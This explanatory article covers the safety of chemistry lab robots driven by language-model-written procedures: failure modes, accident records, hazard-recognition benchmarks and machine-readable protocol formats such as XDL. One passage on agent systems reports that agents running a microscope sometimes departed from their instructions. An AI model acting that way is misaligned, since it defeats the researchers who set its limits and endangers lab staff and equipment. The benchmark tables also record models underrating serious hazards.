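# Safety of chemical laboratory robots that run procedures written by language models

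## How a language model's text becomes a laboratory robot's actions

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments and machines carry them out, with each result informing the next choice. Chemists had robots that could pipette, heat and stir before they had language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but a specialist had to program every run. Since 2023 researchers have connected the two, so a request typed in plain English can make a robot arm move and a flask heat up. The language model turns the request into a protocol, which lists the steps of an experiment in order, with the materials, amounts and conditions. A chemist working from a faulty protocol may notice the fault before starting, but a robot carries it out, which may ruin a sample, break an instrument, start a fire or release toxic gas.

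### One request, followed through

In a school-level example, the goal is to find how much baking-soda solution neutralises 10 millilitres of vinegar. A language model turns this goal into a protocol: put the vinegar in an open beaker, add the soda solution one millilitre at a time while stirring, wait for the fizzing to stop, measure the acidity, and finish once the reading is neutral.

A laboratory robot can't run a procedure written in ordinary prose. The model or a separate program first rewrites it in a machine-readable format such as XDL (the Chemical Description Language), a restricted notation that software can check and turn into equipment commands. Each step becomes an entry with fields for the action, amount, unit, source and destination. "Wait for the fizzing to stop" fits none of those fields, so the model or program has to replace it with a fixed number of seconds or a condition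 on a sensor reading. Either choice slightly changes the experiment.

Driver software then breaks each entry into equipment commands. For a single "add", the robot picks up a clean tip, lowers it into the soda solution, draws up one millilitre, moves to the beaker, pushes the liquid out and drops the tip. Once the liquid lands in the vinegar, carbon dioxide bubbles off and the addition can't be undone. A pH probe sends a reading to the controlling software, which uses it to decide on the next addition.

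Research laboratories run this loop with harder chemistry. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a cycle of selecting an experiment based on current knowledge, translating it into an executable protocol, running it, analysing the data and updating the model. A statistical search method commonly picks the next experiment. Language models have mostly served as interfaces to the laboratory's software, documentation and protocols.

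The code that connects control software to laboratory instruments is largely custom-written. *LAP* (2026) proposes a common protocol between instruments and agents, which are language models that take actions through software tools instead of only answering in text. According to the paper, the control software of A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory in Berkeley, California, drives 28 devices, each through its own custom-written adapter. Instruments differ in their commands, their data formats and even the meaning of their safety signals, so a system's good behaviour with one set of instruments is weak evidence that it will behave well with another.

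The data sent back to the model can also mislead it. The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a sensor may give a plausible number after a calibration fault. Accurate readings can also support a wrong conclusion. 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, describes a Google test in which an agent running a screen involving the protein myoglobin appeared to have found a better molecule, until a control experiment showed that the molecule did not really recognise its target.

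### What each kind of equipment can do wrong

Liquid handlers are robots that move measured volumes between small wells in a plastic plate. Before releasing a command, Google's software checks for typical faults: a tip striking something, a tip drawing up air from an empty well, or a container on the deck that is not the one the plan assumes. The quantities are small. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) used 0.2 millilitres per well in an automated screen of dye-forming reactions. At that scale, a mistake mostly ruins a sample or damages hardware, though a corrosive drop in the wrong place is still a hazard to whoever cleans the deck.

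Batch synthesis platforms pump liquids between flasks, heat and stir them, and separate the products. One well-known example is the Chemputer, which Liu and colleagues credit with introducing modular robotic synthesis through a chemical programming language. Larger volumes hold more heat, and these platforms can heat a nearly dry flask, add a reagent too fast for the cooling to keep up, or pump into a vessel with no vent.

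A-Lab works with powders and ovens instead. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* lists its problems at night as jammed racks, spilled samples and starting materials that run out. The robots cannot always reset themselves, so an alert wakes a graduate student, who checks the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem from bed.

Mobile robots carry samples between stations. They can drop a container, bump into a person, or deliver the right sample to the wrong instrument, in which case every later step runs correctly but on the wrong material. Fixed arms have a milder version of this problem. Automata (2026), a company that sells laboratory automation, built a demonstration in which a language model diagnoses that labware was left in the wrong slot and prescribes the fix.

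A cloud laboratory has several kinds of equipment and runs experiments that customers submit over the internet. Its particular weakness is that customers are too far away to watch the equipment. In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, write code for an analysis of a caffeine standard at Emerald Cloud Lab. The code was valid and the run finished, but the researchers found from the results that the instrument had injected an air bubble along with the sample.

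### From programmed robots to agents

For years, people wrote the instructions for laboratory robots. Liu and colleagues trace the development of these systems from LeyLab, which combined remote monitoring of reactions with automatic optimisation, through the Chemputer to XDL, which made procedures from the literature executable. Closed-loop laboratories developed in parallel, including Eve in drug discovery and later A-Lab. A-Lab's 2023 paper reported dozens of new materials, and a correction in January 2026 revised the claims about their novelty and the outcomes of the syntheses. In *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) view this first generation as proof that the closed loop works, though limited by narrow scope, equipment that did not interoperate and handwritten rules.

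Language models seemed likely to loosen that last constraint. In Coscientist, the system used for the caffeine run, one copy of GPT-4 acts as the "Planner" and controls the system through four commands. GOOGLE searches the web, DOCUMENTATION looks up equipment manuals, PYTHON runs calculations, and EXPERIMENT either sends code to the hardware or gives a procedure to a person. The PYTHON code runs inside an isolated container so that a bad program cannot damage the user's computer, but the chemistry has no equivalent safeguard.

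In the main test, Boiko and colleagues asked Coscientist to run two standard reactions that join carbon atoms, using a liquid handler and a plate of stock solutions. The system looked up the conditions, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for the robot, but the program used a nonexistent method name to control the heating module. This kind of error is easy to catch because it stops the program, whereas the robot would have run a program with a wrong volume. Coscientist consulted the manual, corrected the name and ran the protocol, and analysis found both expected products. People carried the plates between instruments but made none of the decisions.

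ChemCrow's language model writes down a thought, names a tool and an input for it, and waits while an ordinary program runs the tool and returns the result. The cycle then repeats. In the preprint, *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023), ChemCrow had 17 tools and planned syntheses without carrying them out. In the journal version, published under the same title (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024), it had 18 tools and a connection to RoboRXN, IBM's remotely operated synthesis platform, which made an insect repellent and three catalysts.

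RoboRXN often rejected the first draft of a procedure, with errors such as "not enough solvent". ChemCrow then revised the draft, for instance by adding solvent, until the platform accepted it. Bran and colleagues write that this ability alleviates laboratory safety concerns. That is a generous reading, because an accepted procedure may still have hazards that the platform's rules don't cover.

More systems followed. *AutoLabs* (2025), from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, used several cooperating agents to turn conversation into protocols for a liquid handler. Another 2025 study had agents operate an atomic force microscope, which maps surfaces with a fine probe. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recounts that agents good at answering questions about the field were not reliably good at running the instrument, and that agents sometimes departed from their instructions,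 a fault the microscope study named "sleepwalking". In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic opened a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard, a common driver through which an agent can read values from an instrument and write new settings to it.

### Writing a procedure, writing code and sending commands

How many problems a person can catch depends on what the model produces. When a model writes a protocol for review, a chemist can read it and reject it. The robot does nothing until someone acts on the protocol, so safety depends on how carefully that person reads it.

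Code is harder to review, since the reader has to know both the chemistry and the programming interface, and one loop can stand for hundreds of additions. Xie, He and Castellanos-Gomez (2026), in *Toward Full Autonomous Laboratory Instrumentation Control with Large Language Models*, explored this use of models for researchers who cannot program, and went on to agents that operate the instruments themselves. Some systems drop the review altogether: *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026) describes a microscope agent whose Python code runs directly. Code does have one advantage, which is that a finished script can do the same thing every time. At QuEra, a quantum-computing company that tried the Model Hardware Standard, a model developed the program that restores a laser's frequency, but no model takes part when the program runs, according to elmerdata.ai,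 in *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*

When an agent sends commands itself, it chooses each one after reading the result of the previous one, so no complete procedure exists beforehand for anyone to approve. A person can only approve limits in advance, watch the run, or confirm single actions. The commands are often short structured text, which a program parses into a call to a specific instrument function. This makes it easy to check individual commands but not the whole sequence.

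Working laboratories in 2026 use all of these arrangements. At A-Lab, an agent interprets results and proposes the next round, while people set the direction. Scientific American reports that visitors to an open day at Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company, typed requests in plain language and had their experiments run, and that an OpenAI agent connected to Ginkgo's equipment worked through more than 36,000 reactions and cut the cost of making a protein by 40 percent against a published benchmark. Models also keep some of Ginkgo's records. In *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (Riddle, 2026), co-founder Reshma Shetty recalls first seeing a notebook entry that a model had written.

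Liu and colleagues built an agent that chose which samples to send to a chemical analyser, within limits that a researcher had approved. Its longest stretch without a message from that researcher lasted nearly eight and a half hours, during which it submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results. According to elmerdata.ai, an agent at Carnegie Mellon University judged a dilution curve too poor, threw the plate away and repeated the experiment with the top concentration halved, without anyone intervening. The material was a harmless dye, and the team had meant the agent to have that freedom. Google's team still describes its system as a research prototype in which scientists check the protocols and supervise the robot.

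### Why a valid command can be dangerous

A syntax check tests whether a procedure obeys the rules of its notation. The command "Add 10 millilitres of soda solution to vessel 3" passes whether vessel 3 is an open beaker of vinegar or a tightly capped vial of it. The mixture fizzes in either vessel, but the capped vial traps the gas, and pressure builds until the cap or the glass gives way. The check cannot detect this danger because the command contains no information about what is in vessel 3 or whether it is capped.

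A language model can write a valid protocol that is physically unsafe to run. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, calls this problem the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap". Its examples include wrong reaction conditions, steps in the wrong order and out-of-date safety knowledge. These could cause equipment collisions, toxic releases or thermal runaway, in which a reaction heats itself faster than the apparatus can cool it. Tests of models' safety knowledge have found serious failures.

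*Safe-SDL* attributes this gap to language models' reliance on statistical patterns in text, without a causal grasp of physical processes. That can be only part of the explanation, because a human programmer's script has the same gap. The parser does not check whether a vial is capped, whoever wrote the line. Models have improved quickly, and better ones should write fewer bad steps, but even an excellent model needs a sensor or an accurate record to determine whether a vial is capped.

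A robot command can be valid and still make a physical problem worse, as in a harmless case at the biotechnology company Genentech. A model running a routine protein measurement met an error caused by bubbles in a thick solution. It retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred up more bubbles. Retrying often fixes a software fault, but researchers had to explain to the model that this problem was physical. Anthropic cites the episode as a reason its model still needs expert oversight.

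Chemists at the bench make many checks that no one writes into the procedure. They would probably notice a reaction foaming, and they can feel that a flask is too warm, smell a leak, or stop because a solution has turned brown. They also fill in missing steps as they read. A procedure may say "stir for an hour, then filter" and leave out the quench, the step that destroys leftover reactive material before anyone opens the flask. An experienced chemist adds the quench, but a robot following the text filters without it.

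*General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2026) calls this tacit knowledge, and includes in it the ability to anticipate problems from experience. Models can learn little of it from text, because existing datasets contain little about failed experiments or the reasoning behind routine laboratory work. Some conditions are never recorded at all, such as the change in a room's air between winter and summer.

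Instruments can replace some of what a chemist would notice in person. A temperature probe can detect the heat a chemist would feel by touching the flask, if someone has installed it in the right place and written a rule for what happens when the reading is high. The agent in the dye experiment used measurements alone to flag two wells as probable failed transfers, and neither well gave usable data. This kind of check is adequate for failed transfers, but it detects problems only after they happen, which is too late for a runaway reaction.

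### Hazard, risk and interlock

Safety engineers distinguish hazard from risk. A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as gas under pressure, while risk combines the likelihood of that harm with its severity. With the same two chemicals, one millilitre of soda solution in an open beaker carries almost no risk, but a litre in a sealed bottle carries a good deal. Automation can reduce risk because fewer people stand near the flask, but it can also increase risk because a small fault may go on for hours with nobody there to see it.

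An interlock is a device or fixed program that blocks or stops an action when a safety condition fails, regardless of the controlling software's commands. For example, a switch can cut the heater when a door opens. An instruction telling the model never to exceed 60 °C is not an interlock, because the same model that makes the mistake would have to apply the rule. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* says interlocks should keep working even if the model, the network or the control software fails. It adds that a common driver can expose an instrument's safety limits to an agent but cannot determine whether those limits are correct.

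The hazards described so far are accidents. Misuse starts with a person who intends harm or wants a product that the laboratory should not make. The ChemCrow preprint already treated accidents and misuse under separate headings, and they need different checks. A temperature cut-out protects equally well against careless and malicious requests, but it does not stop someone from making a forbidden product at room temperature. Screening the product and the customer may stop that order, but it would not stop the procedures involving the vinegar and the capped vial.

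## Listing what can go wrong and measuring what models miss

The capped vial of vinegar is one example of the many ways a procedure can go wrong. Sorting faults by where they originate is useful because the origin largely determines which check can catch them. For example, comparing the robot's instructions with the original text reveals a number that the model invented, but not a misprint in the original.

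| Where the fault enters | Everyday example |
|---|---|
| Defective source text | A worksheet calls for 100 millilitres of soda solution where its author meant 10, and the model copies the figure correctly. |
| Omitted or invented parameter | The worksheet gives no waiting time between additions, so the model fills in five seconds. |
| Wrong order of steps | The robot caps the vial first and waits for the fizzing to stop afterwards. |
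| False belief about a vessel | The software lists a beaker as empty after a wash that never ran, and the beaker still holds vinegar. |
| Command beyond the hardware's range | The model tells a one-millilitre pipette to draw up five millilitres. |
| Unrecognised chemical hazard | The plan warms rubbing alcohol on a hotplate as if it were water and ignores the flammable vapour. |
| Two jobs competing for one instrument | One experiment moves the only pH probe to its own beaker while another is still waiting for a reading. |

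Some of these faults have already damaged equipment. At the Hein Lab, a robotic chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia, a machine that weighs out powders has a software-controlled glass door. Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues (2024) report in *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* that the door has broken more than once because a programmer forgot the command to open it. If the programmer forgets the command to remove the finished vial, the next vial collides with the one still in the machine.

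Wrong assumptions about vessels are harder to spot because the robot may carry on regardless. On a mock-up of the Hein Lab, a collaborator of the RABIT team deleted the step in which an arm picks up a vial, and the arm went through the rest of the experiment without one. The gripper had no pressure sensor, and no camera monitored the arm. Mobile robots have a similar weakness. *PREVENT* (2025), which proposes a safety system for them, reports that their laser and force sensors do not detect small hazards in their path, such as a vial, a contaminated glove or a spill.

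The system can also be wrong about the chemistry. *Safe-SDL* describes a synthesis that made both the intended product and a by-product of exactly the same mass. The system relied on mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, so it treated the result as a success, continued to the next steps and ended up with a complex mixture.

Commands that exceed the limits of the equipment or materials seem to be common. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026), a review of work on materials such as gels, lists violated constraints among the most frequent failures. Agents propose settings outside an instrument's range, or mixtures that clog the dispenser or set too early. Most of these proposals only waste a run. Instruments also drift and reagents age, so a limit measured last month may no longer hold.

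Software that restarts failed runs has to distinguish temporary faults from those that will recur. In the agent-run laboratory described in *La Agente Óptima* (2026), most unexpected faults are temporary, such as a lost device or a sensor timeout, and the software restarts the run after them. It does not restart automatically after an impossible recipe or a programming error, because the run would fail the same way again.

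Jobs that compete for equipment can cause collisions. On the Hein Lab mock-up, the collaborator sent a second arm to a spot near the vial rack where the first arm was parked, and the two arms hit each other. The checking software raised no alarm. The arms came from different makers and used separate coordinate systems, and converting between the systems left an average error of three centimetres. *Safe-SDL* proposes that each job lock the equipment it needs before starting, so that no other job can send conflicting commands.

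### The record of accidents and near misses

None of these cases injured anyone. A human programmer's mistake broke the powder machine's door. The cases involving language models were milder, such as the air bubble at Emerald Cloud Lab and the bubbles that Genentech's agent stirred up.

*Safe-SDL* lists more serious incidents in automated laboratories: reactions that overheated under conditions an AI had recommended, incompatible reagents combined after a mix-up, robot collisions, and biological experiments with compromised containment. It doesn't give the laboratory or date for any of them, so readers can't tell how serious they were or how much the model contributed.

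Incident records for ordinary laboratories are poor too. The American Chemical Society's Division of Chemical Health and Safety wrote in *laboratory lessons learned* (2020), which introduced a form for collecting reports, that "no one knows how often such laboratory incidents occur". *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites a US Chemical Safety Board count of 57 deaths and 227 serious injuries from accidental releases between April 2020 and July 2024. That count covers chemical accidents in general and does not give a rate for automated laboratories.

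Near misses would be a better source because there are more of them. *Close Call/Near Miss Reporting*, a page from the safety office of the University of California, Santa Barbara, defines a near miss as any incident that could escalate into an accident. Its examples include equipment failures and unexpected reactions. Many of the night-time jams and spills at A-Lab would meet that definition.

Public collections of such events are small. *LabRobFail* (2026), a benchmark for recognising robot failures in chemical laboratories, identifies the scarcity of large-scale failure data as a main obstacle and uses simulation to produce failures instead. Wattoo and colleagues found no earlier work on the safety of self-driving laboratories to compare their results with. Laboratories without safety sensors will fail to detect some near misses, and a second laboratory they visited at their university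 had given up its sensors because of false alarms and malfunctions.

Planted faults can show how much damage a small error might do. The RABIT team's collaborator made 16 changes to experiment scripts while acting as a naive programmer. The team judged that six of them could have broken expensive equipment, six could have damaged walls, platforms or cheap objects nearby, one could have broken glassware, and three would have wasted material. The collaborator chose these faults, so the proportions don't measure how often each kind occurs. The severity scale also stops at broken equipment and has no category for injuries or fires.

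*Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) calls for safeguards against everything from near misses to catastrophic failures. Nobody can yet calculate an accident rate for procedures written by language models, because there is no reliable count of accidents or runs. Few accidents are known, which may reflect good safety, a small number of laboratories working with mild chemicals, or poor reporting.

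### Hazard knowledge on paper

With so few accidents to study, researchers have mostly tested the models. *ChemSafetyBench* (2024) covers accidents and misuse. In its examples of dangerous answers, a model wrongly assures someone that a chemical is safe to handle or transport, or gives guidance for making an illegal drug. The benchmark has more than 30,000 items, according to *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025). A GPT model helps to grade the answers, so the scores depend partly on that model's assessment of chemical safety.

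LabSafety Bench tests language models on working safely in a laboratory. It has 632 text-only multiple-choice questions, 133 with an image, and 3,128 open-ended items based on 404 realistic scenarios. The multiple-choice questions follow US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protocols. Experts curated the reference answers and cross-checked the items. In one scenario, students heat flammable solvents in open containers on hotplates, and the model has to list the risks that remain even if everyone uses the equipment correctly.

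Zhou and colleagues tested 19 models, the newest of them from early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored highest on both the text questions (86.55 percent) and the image questions (84.96 percent). DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, scored 84.49 percent on the text questions. In a separate human test, 50 people averaged 65.52 percent, so the best models already scored higher than the average participant on test questions.

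The open-ended items were harder. No model reached 70 percent when asked to name the hazards in a scenario, although DeepSeek-R1 scored 85.85 percent at predicting the consequences of an action. Models averaged 70.31 percent on the most common hazards but scored only 52.91 percent on improper operation, which is worrying for a robot laboratory because many faults there are improper operations.

GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, scored highest at naming hazards, with 67.85 percent. It wrote longer lists than the other models, and a longer list is more likely to include the expected answers. When every model had to name exactly three, five or ten hazards, GPT-4o and the newer o3-mini scored higher than GPT-4o-mini, so the original ranking partly reflected list length.

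The wrong answers were often plausible. In one question about toxicity, GPT-4o reasoned that two liver poisons must strengthen each other's effects, when the effects only add up. The most common error across models was putting safety priorities in the wrong order. Their responses to the scenarios also tended to focus on a few dramatic hazards and leave out others.

Extra training helped the smaller models substantially, but letting a model look up reference documents before answering often lowered its score. *Contextual Distraction* (2026), a blog post written when the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2026, highlights this finding and warns in its subtitle that such look-ups aren't "a Seatbelt". Adding chemistry tools, as ChemCrow does, gave inconsistent gains.

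These scores are out of date, because developers have since replaced the tested models several times. The team's survey of graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame may stay relevant longer. More than 10 percent regularly used language models for experimental design and details, and more than 30 percent rated their trust in the models' suggestions at three or more on a five-point scale. Three is the midpoint, so this group includes people with only moderate trust, and the survey covers a single university. The results still matter if labs rely on chemists to catch a model's mistakes when reading a protocol, because a chemist who trusts the model may check less carefully.

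### Recognising danger in a real scene

A robot usually has to detect hazards through its cameras rather than read about them in a written question. For *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) photographed 164 laboratory tasks at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink, using cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists. Each task has one of four danger levels. The robot may proceed with a harmless task, but should double-check a low-risk one, stop and raise an alert at a moderate risk, and refuse a high-risk task.

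Human experts wrote the first tasks from OSHA rules, GPT-5.2 generated more, and the team selected the final set. Experts also reviewed the multiple-choice questions, which a program had generated. The benchmark has 1,439 questions about the images. In a separate test, models had to identify what was unsafe, explain the danger and write a plan. The team compared their answers with human annotations, and the safety score is the average of ten measures from this test.

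| | Multiple choice (%) | Safety score (%) | Serious hazards rated too low (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 92.0 | 87.3 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 32.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 | 22.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2 | 51.2 | 26.5 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 74.9 | 48.6 | 34.3 |
| OpenAI o3 | 78.5 | 48.5 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 41.7 | 28.6 |

The last column covers tasks with a moderate or high risk, where the robot should stop or refuse. GPT-5.2 underestimated the risk in about a third of them. Someone choosing a model from this table by its multiple-choice score would have picked OpenAI's o3, which had the worst record on serious hazards.

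The models struggled partly because they neglected transparent containers, which is a serious handicap in a laboratory full of flasks. When Sun and colleagues mapped which parts of an image the models attended to, they found that the models concentrated on opaque, high-contrast objects instead. Sharper images and close views from the wrist cameras helped. Models built specifically for robots had no clear advantage over general ones. Performance fell substantially when the team removed the explicit safety rules from the instructions.

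GPT-4o, which graded the plans, probably scored the models' plans too high. It gave GPT-5.2's plans 86.6 out of 100, though only half of them matched what the experts had written. Some of that gap exists because a good plan can differ from the expert's. But the human annotators' plans scored only slightly higher, at 88.4, and matched the experts' 85.4 percent of the time.

LABSHIELD's scores date from March 2026, and newer models may well do better. GPT-5.2 helped write tasks that the team then tested it on, which could have raised or lowered its score. The images came from a real robot, but the models only answered questions about them, so a model that gave the right answer might still have moved the arm badly.

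### Acting on what has just happened

*Labference* (November 2026) tests whether a robot's next action fits the result of its last one. Suppose a robot has to bring a balance to 200 grams. The robot should add 50 grams if the display reads 150, and 20 grams if it reads 180. If the weight misses the pan, the reading stays the same and the robot still needs to add the same amount. *Labference* scores the choice of weight separately from the handling, since a robot can choose the wrong weight and still place it correctly.

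The first results come from a simulated arm doing the easiest version of this task. In this version, an unknown sample is already on the balance, and exactly one of four weights (10, 20, 50 or 100 grams) brings the total to the target.

| System | Trials | Chose the right weight | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 50 | 20% | 16% |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 50 | 18% | 8% |
| GPT-driven control | 10 | 100% | 80% |

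π0.5 and GR00T-N1.5 are models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. Each had trained on 180 demonstrations of the task. They had learned to move weights, but apparently not to choose them, since picking one of the four at random would be right a quarter of the time. In one failed run the balance read 170 grams, the target was 180, and π0.5 added the 100-gram weight.

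The GPT-driven system, by contrast, chose correctly every time but sometimes gripped a weight at an angle and dropped it. It also needed about 30 minutes of computation per trial for about 50 seconds of movement. The simulator pauses while the model computes, but a real reaction would continue, so a model that takes minutes to respond to a rising temperature may choose the right action too late.

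These are early results. At the 95 percent confidence level, eight successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 44 to 97 percent. Starting conditions also varied differently in the GPT trials than in the other two sets, so the comparison is rough. *Labference* also defines tests of loading a centrifuge and of finding a tube again after its rack has moved, but has not yet reported results for them.

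### What a score implies for a laboratory

These benchmark scores estimate how often a model misses a hazard in a chosen set of questions, so they are not accident rates. The accident rate also depends on how often the hazard comes up in the laboratory's own work, how often the other checks miss it too, and how often an unnoticed hazard does harm.

Suppose 20 of a laboratory's 1,000 runs would add soda solution to a capped vial of vinegar. A model that misses 30 percent of such cases misses six. If a camera that looks for caps catches five of the six, one reaches the robot. A second laboratory uses the same model and camera, but 200 of its 1,000 runs would do so. At the same miss rates, ten of those reach the robot, although the model's benchmark score hasn't changed.

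An average score also doesn't show which questions a model got wrong. Two models may each answer 90 percent correctly, but one makes mistakes about labelling rules while the other fails to recognise gas building up in a closed vessel. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet had identical multiple-choice scores on LABSHIELD, yet their safety scores differed by almost ten points. For a decision about a particular laboratory, a model's results on that laboratory's serious hazards matter more than its overall score. Even those results may miss a rare, severe error if the benchmark has only a few questions of that kind.

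A low score matters much more when an agent sends commands directly to the robot than when the model only drafts a protocol that must pass an independent check before the robot runs it. The checks also must not share the model's sources of error. If the model and the cap check both rely on an inventory record that wrongly lists the vial as open, the check will miss all six cases in the first laboratory. A second vision model may be little better as a backup, because it could overlook the same clear glass.

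## Choosing the format in which the procedure is written for the machine

Procedures written in ordinary prose are hard to check before the robot moves because they leave too much out. *Chemputation and the Standardization of Chemical Informatics* (Hammer, Leonov and colleagues, 2021) points out that most published procedures omit details a machine needs, such as how fast to stir or to add a reagent. A standard format has a named field for each of these details, so a program can find an empty field and stop the run.

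A fixed format also makes review easier. A reviewer can compare two versions of a procedure line by line, approve one, and know that the approved file is the one that will run. After an accident, the file shows what the robot was supposed to do. Laboratories that share a format can share a checker instead of each writing their own.

The timing of the checks also matters. Alampara and colleagues borrow the terms "compiled" and "interpreted" from programming. In compiled automation, software translates the whole procedure into equipment commands before anything moves. In interpreted automation, an agent sends commands one at a time, so there is no complete procedure to check. A hybrid system fixes the plan for each run and lets the model revise it between runs. If the plan specifies 1,000 millilitres of solvent for equipment that holds 100, a hybrid system can flag the error before the run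 starts.

### XDL and the running example

Leroy Cronin's group at the University of Glasgow introduced XDL in 2019 and still maintains it. An XDL file lists the hardware, then the reagents, then the steps of the procedure in order. The example from here on is a neutralisation: half a litre of hydrochloric acid at 0.5 mol/L, and the same volume and strength of sodium hydroxide, in a stirred vessel. In simplified XDL-style notation it looks like this:

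```xml
<Synthesis>
  <Hardware>
    <Component id="reactor" type="reactor"/>
  </Hardware>
  <Reagents>
    <Reagent name="hydrochloric acid" concentration="0.5 mol/L"/>
    <Reagent name="sodium hydroxide" concentration="0.5 mol/L"/>
  </Reagents>
  <Procedure>
    <Add vessel="reactor" reagent="hydrochloric acid" volume="500 mL"/>
    <StartStir vessel="reactor" speed="300 rpm"/>
    <Add vessel="reactor" reagent="sodium hydroxide" volume="500 mL" time="30 min"/>
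    <StopStir vessel="reactor"/>
  </Procedure>
</Synthesis>
```

Concentration in mol/L is the number of moles of acid or alkali in each litre of solution. Half a litre of either one at 0.5 mol/L contains 0.25 moles, so the two neutralise each other and leave about a litre of dilute salt water. The liquid warms as they react, which is one reason to add the sodium hydroxide slowly.

A separate graph of the actual equipment covers the pumps, valves and robot arms, which this file does not mention. Hammer and colleagues describe each module as a node with a network address, and each pipe or robot path between modules as an edge. They also recommend recording the type and volume of every vessel.

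Software then compiles the XDL file against the graph. It matches "reactor" to a real vessel, finds a route to it from the acid bottle, and writes a file of commands for that platform. The sample code for the Cronin Group's *XDL* package does this in two lines, one to load the procedure and one to prepare it for a named graph. If the platform has no stirrer, the laboratory can find out that the stirring step cannot run before any liquid moves.

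XDL keeps the chemistry and the equipment in separate files, so one procedure can run on different machines, though not always with the same result. *Reproducibility in automated chemistry laboratories using computer science abstractions* (Canty and Abolhasani, 2024) describes a procedure that specified the same quantity of water for a quench on a Chemputer and a Kinova robot. The machines dosed different amounts, and the mix of products changed. In a difficult crystallisation, two Chemputers that used different techniques had yields of 87 and 47 percent. A laboratory that has safely run an XDL file on one machine therefore still needs to measure what a second machine delivers.

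### What a checker catches and what it passes

Small changes to the neutralisation file show how far a checker can go.

| Change to the file | What happens |
|---|---|
| The second "Add" names "reactor2", which the hardware section does not list | The checker rejects an undeclared vessel. |
| The volume is "500" with no unit | A strict checker rejects the missing unit. |
| A step uses the action "Pour", which is not in the vocabulary | The checker rejects an unknown action. |
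| The graph lists the reactor as holding 750 millilitres | The file passes the syntax check. Compilation can reject it, if the software adds up the volumes. |
| Stirring starts after both additions | The file passes. |
| The sodium hydroxide is "5 mol/L" instead of "0.5 mol/L" | The file passes. |

*Errors are Useful Prompts* (2023) presents CLAIRify, a system in which a language model drafts a procedure in XDL and a separate program checks each draft against XDL's rules. A draft that passes is guaranteed to be syntactically valid, but its chemistry may still be wrong.

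The wrong concentration gets through because 5 mol/L is an ordinary strength, with a number and a unit in the right field. The pump delivers a volume and cannot measure strength, so if the bottle on the platform contains 0.5 mol/L, the run goes as planned and only the record is wrong. But if someone prepares the solution from the file, the reactor receives 2.5 moles of sodium hydroxide for 0.25 moles of acid, producing a litre of strongly caustic liquid that the laboratory staff believe is salt water.

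If the format always puts the concentration in the same field, it is easy to add a rule against solutions that are too concentrated. For example, one line of code can refuse anything above 1 mol/L. A chemist still has to choose that limit, and a laboratory that regularly uses stronger solutions would need a higher one.

Checkers also miss whatever their designers forgot to specify. Canty and Abolhasani describe each operation as a contract that states what information the operation needs, what it does and which errors it can report. Their sample contract for moving liquid requires a source, a destination and a volume. They note that it does not ensure that the source holds enough liquid or that the destination has room for it. A checker that enforced only this contract would let the robot overfill a vessel.

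### Autoprotocol, LabOP, vendor Python and SiLA 2

XDL suits chemistry in flasks. Autoprotocol came from cloud laboratories, where much of the work is moving small volumes between plates. *PRISM* (Hsu, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a specification for general actions such as pipetting, incubating, sealing and measuring. Its instructions are written in JSON, a common text format for data, and can specify details as fine as the speed at which a pipette draws up liquid. A machine that can't control that speed may ignore the setting, which makes the file easier to reuse but changes the experiment.

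LabOP, the Laboratory Open Protocol language, is an open format for biology protocols that Bartley and colleagues presented in 2023. It can represent both a protocol and the record of what happened during a run. Software can export a LabOP protocol as written instructions for a person, as Autoprotocol, or as code for a liquid handler. A reviewer can then check the protocol by reading the plain-language version, provided the export is faithful.

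Many laboratories skip these formats and write procedures in Python, which Alampara and colleagues call the de facto protocol language. Robot makers such as Opentrons supply a library of Python commands for their own machines, and the open-source PyLabRobot works with liquid handlers from several makers. A vendor's simulator can run a script without the robot. According to Hsu and colleagues, earlier projects in which language models wrote such scripts found that these simulators detect syntax errors but not physical failures.

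SiLA 2 is a standard for communication between software and instruments, and it doesn't describe experiments. A heater that supports SiLA 2 offers a command for setting the temperature and a way to read it, but the standard doesn't cover the purpose of the heating. An XDL step could reach the heater through SiLA 2, so a laboratory can use both. Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard operates at the same level as SiLA 2.

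| Format | What it describes | What software can check before a run | Who maintains it | Where it is used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XDL | Steps of a synthesis, independent of equipment | Actions, units, declared vessels, and fit with the equipment graph | Cronin's group in Glasgow | Glasgow and some other research groups |
| Autoprotocol | Detailed operations on samples and plates | Required fields and units in each instruction | Published by Strateos, a cloud-laboratory company | Mainly cloud laboratories |
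| LabOP | Biology protocols and records of their runs | Structure of the protocol and links between steps | An open community | Mostly its own developers and early users |
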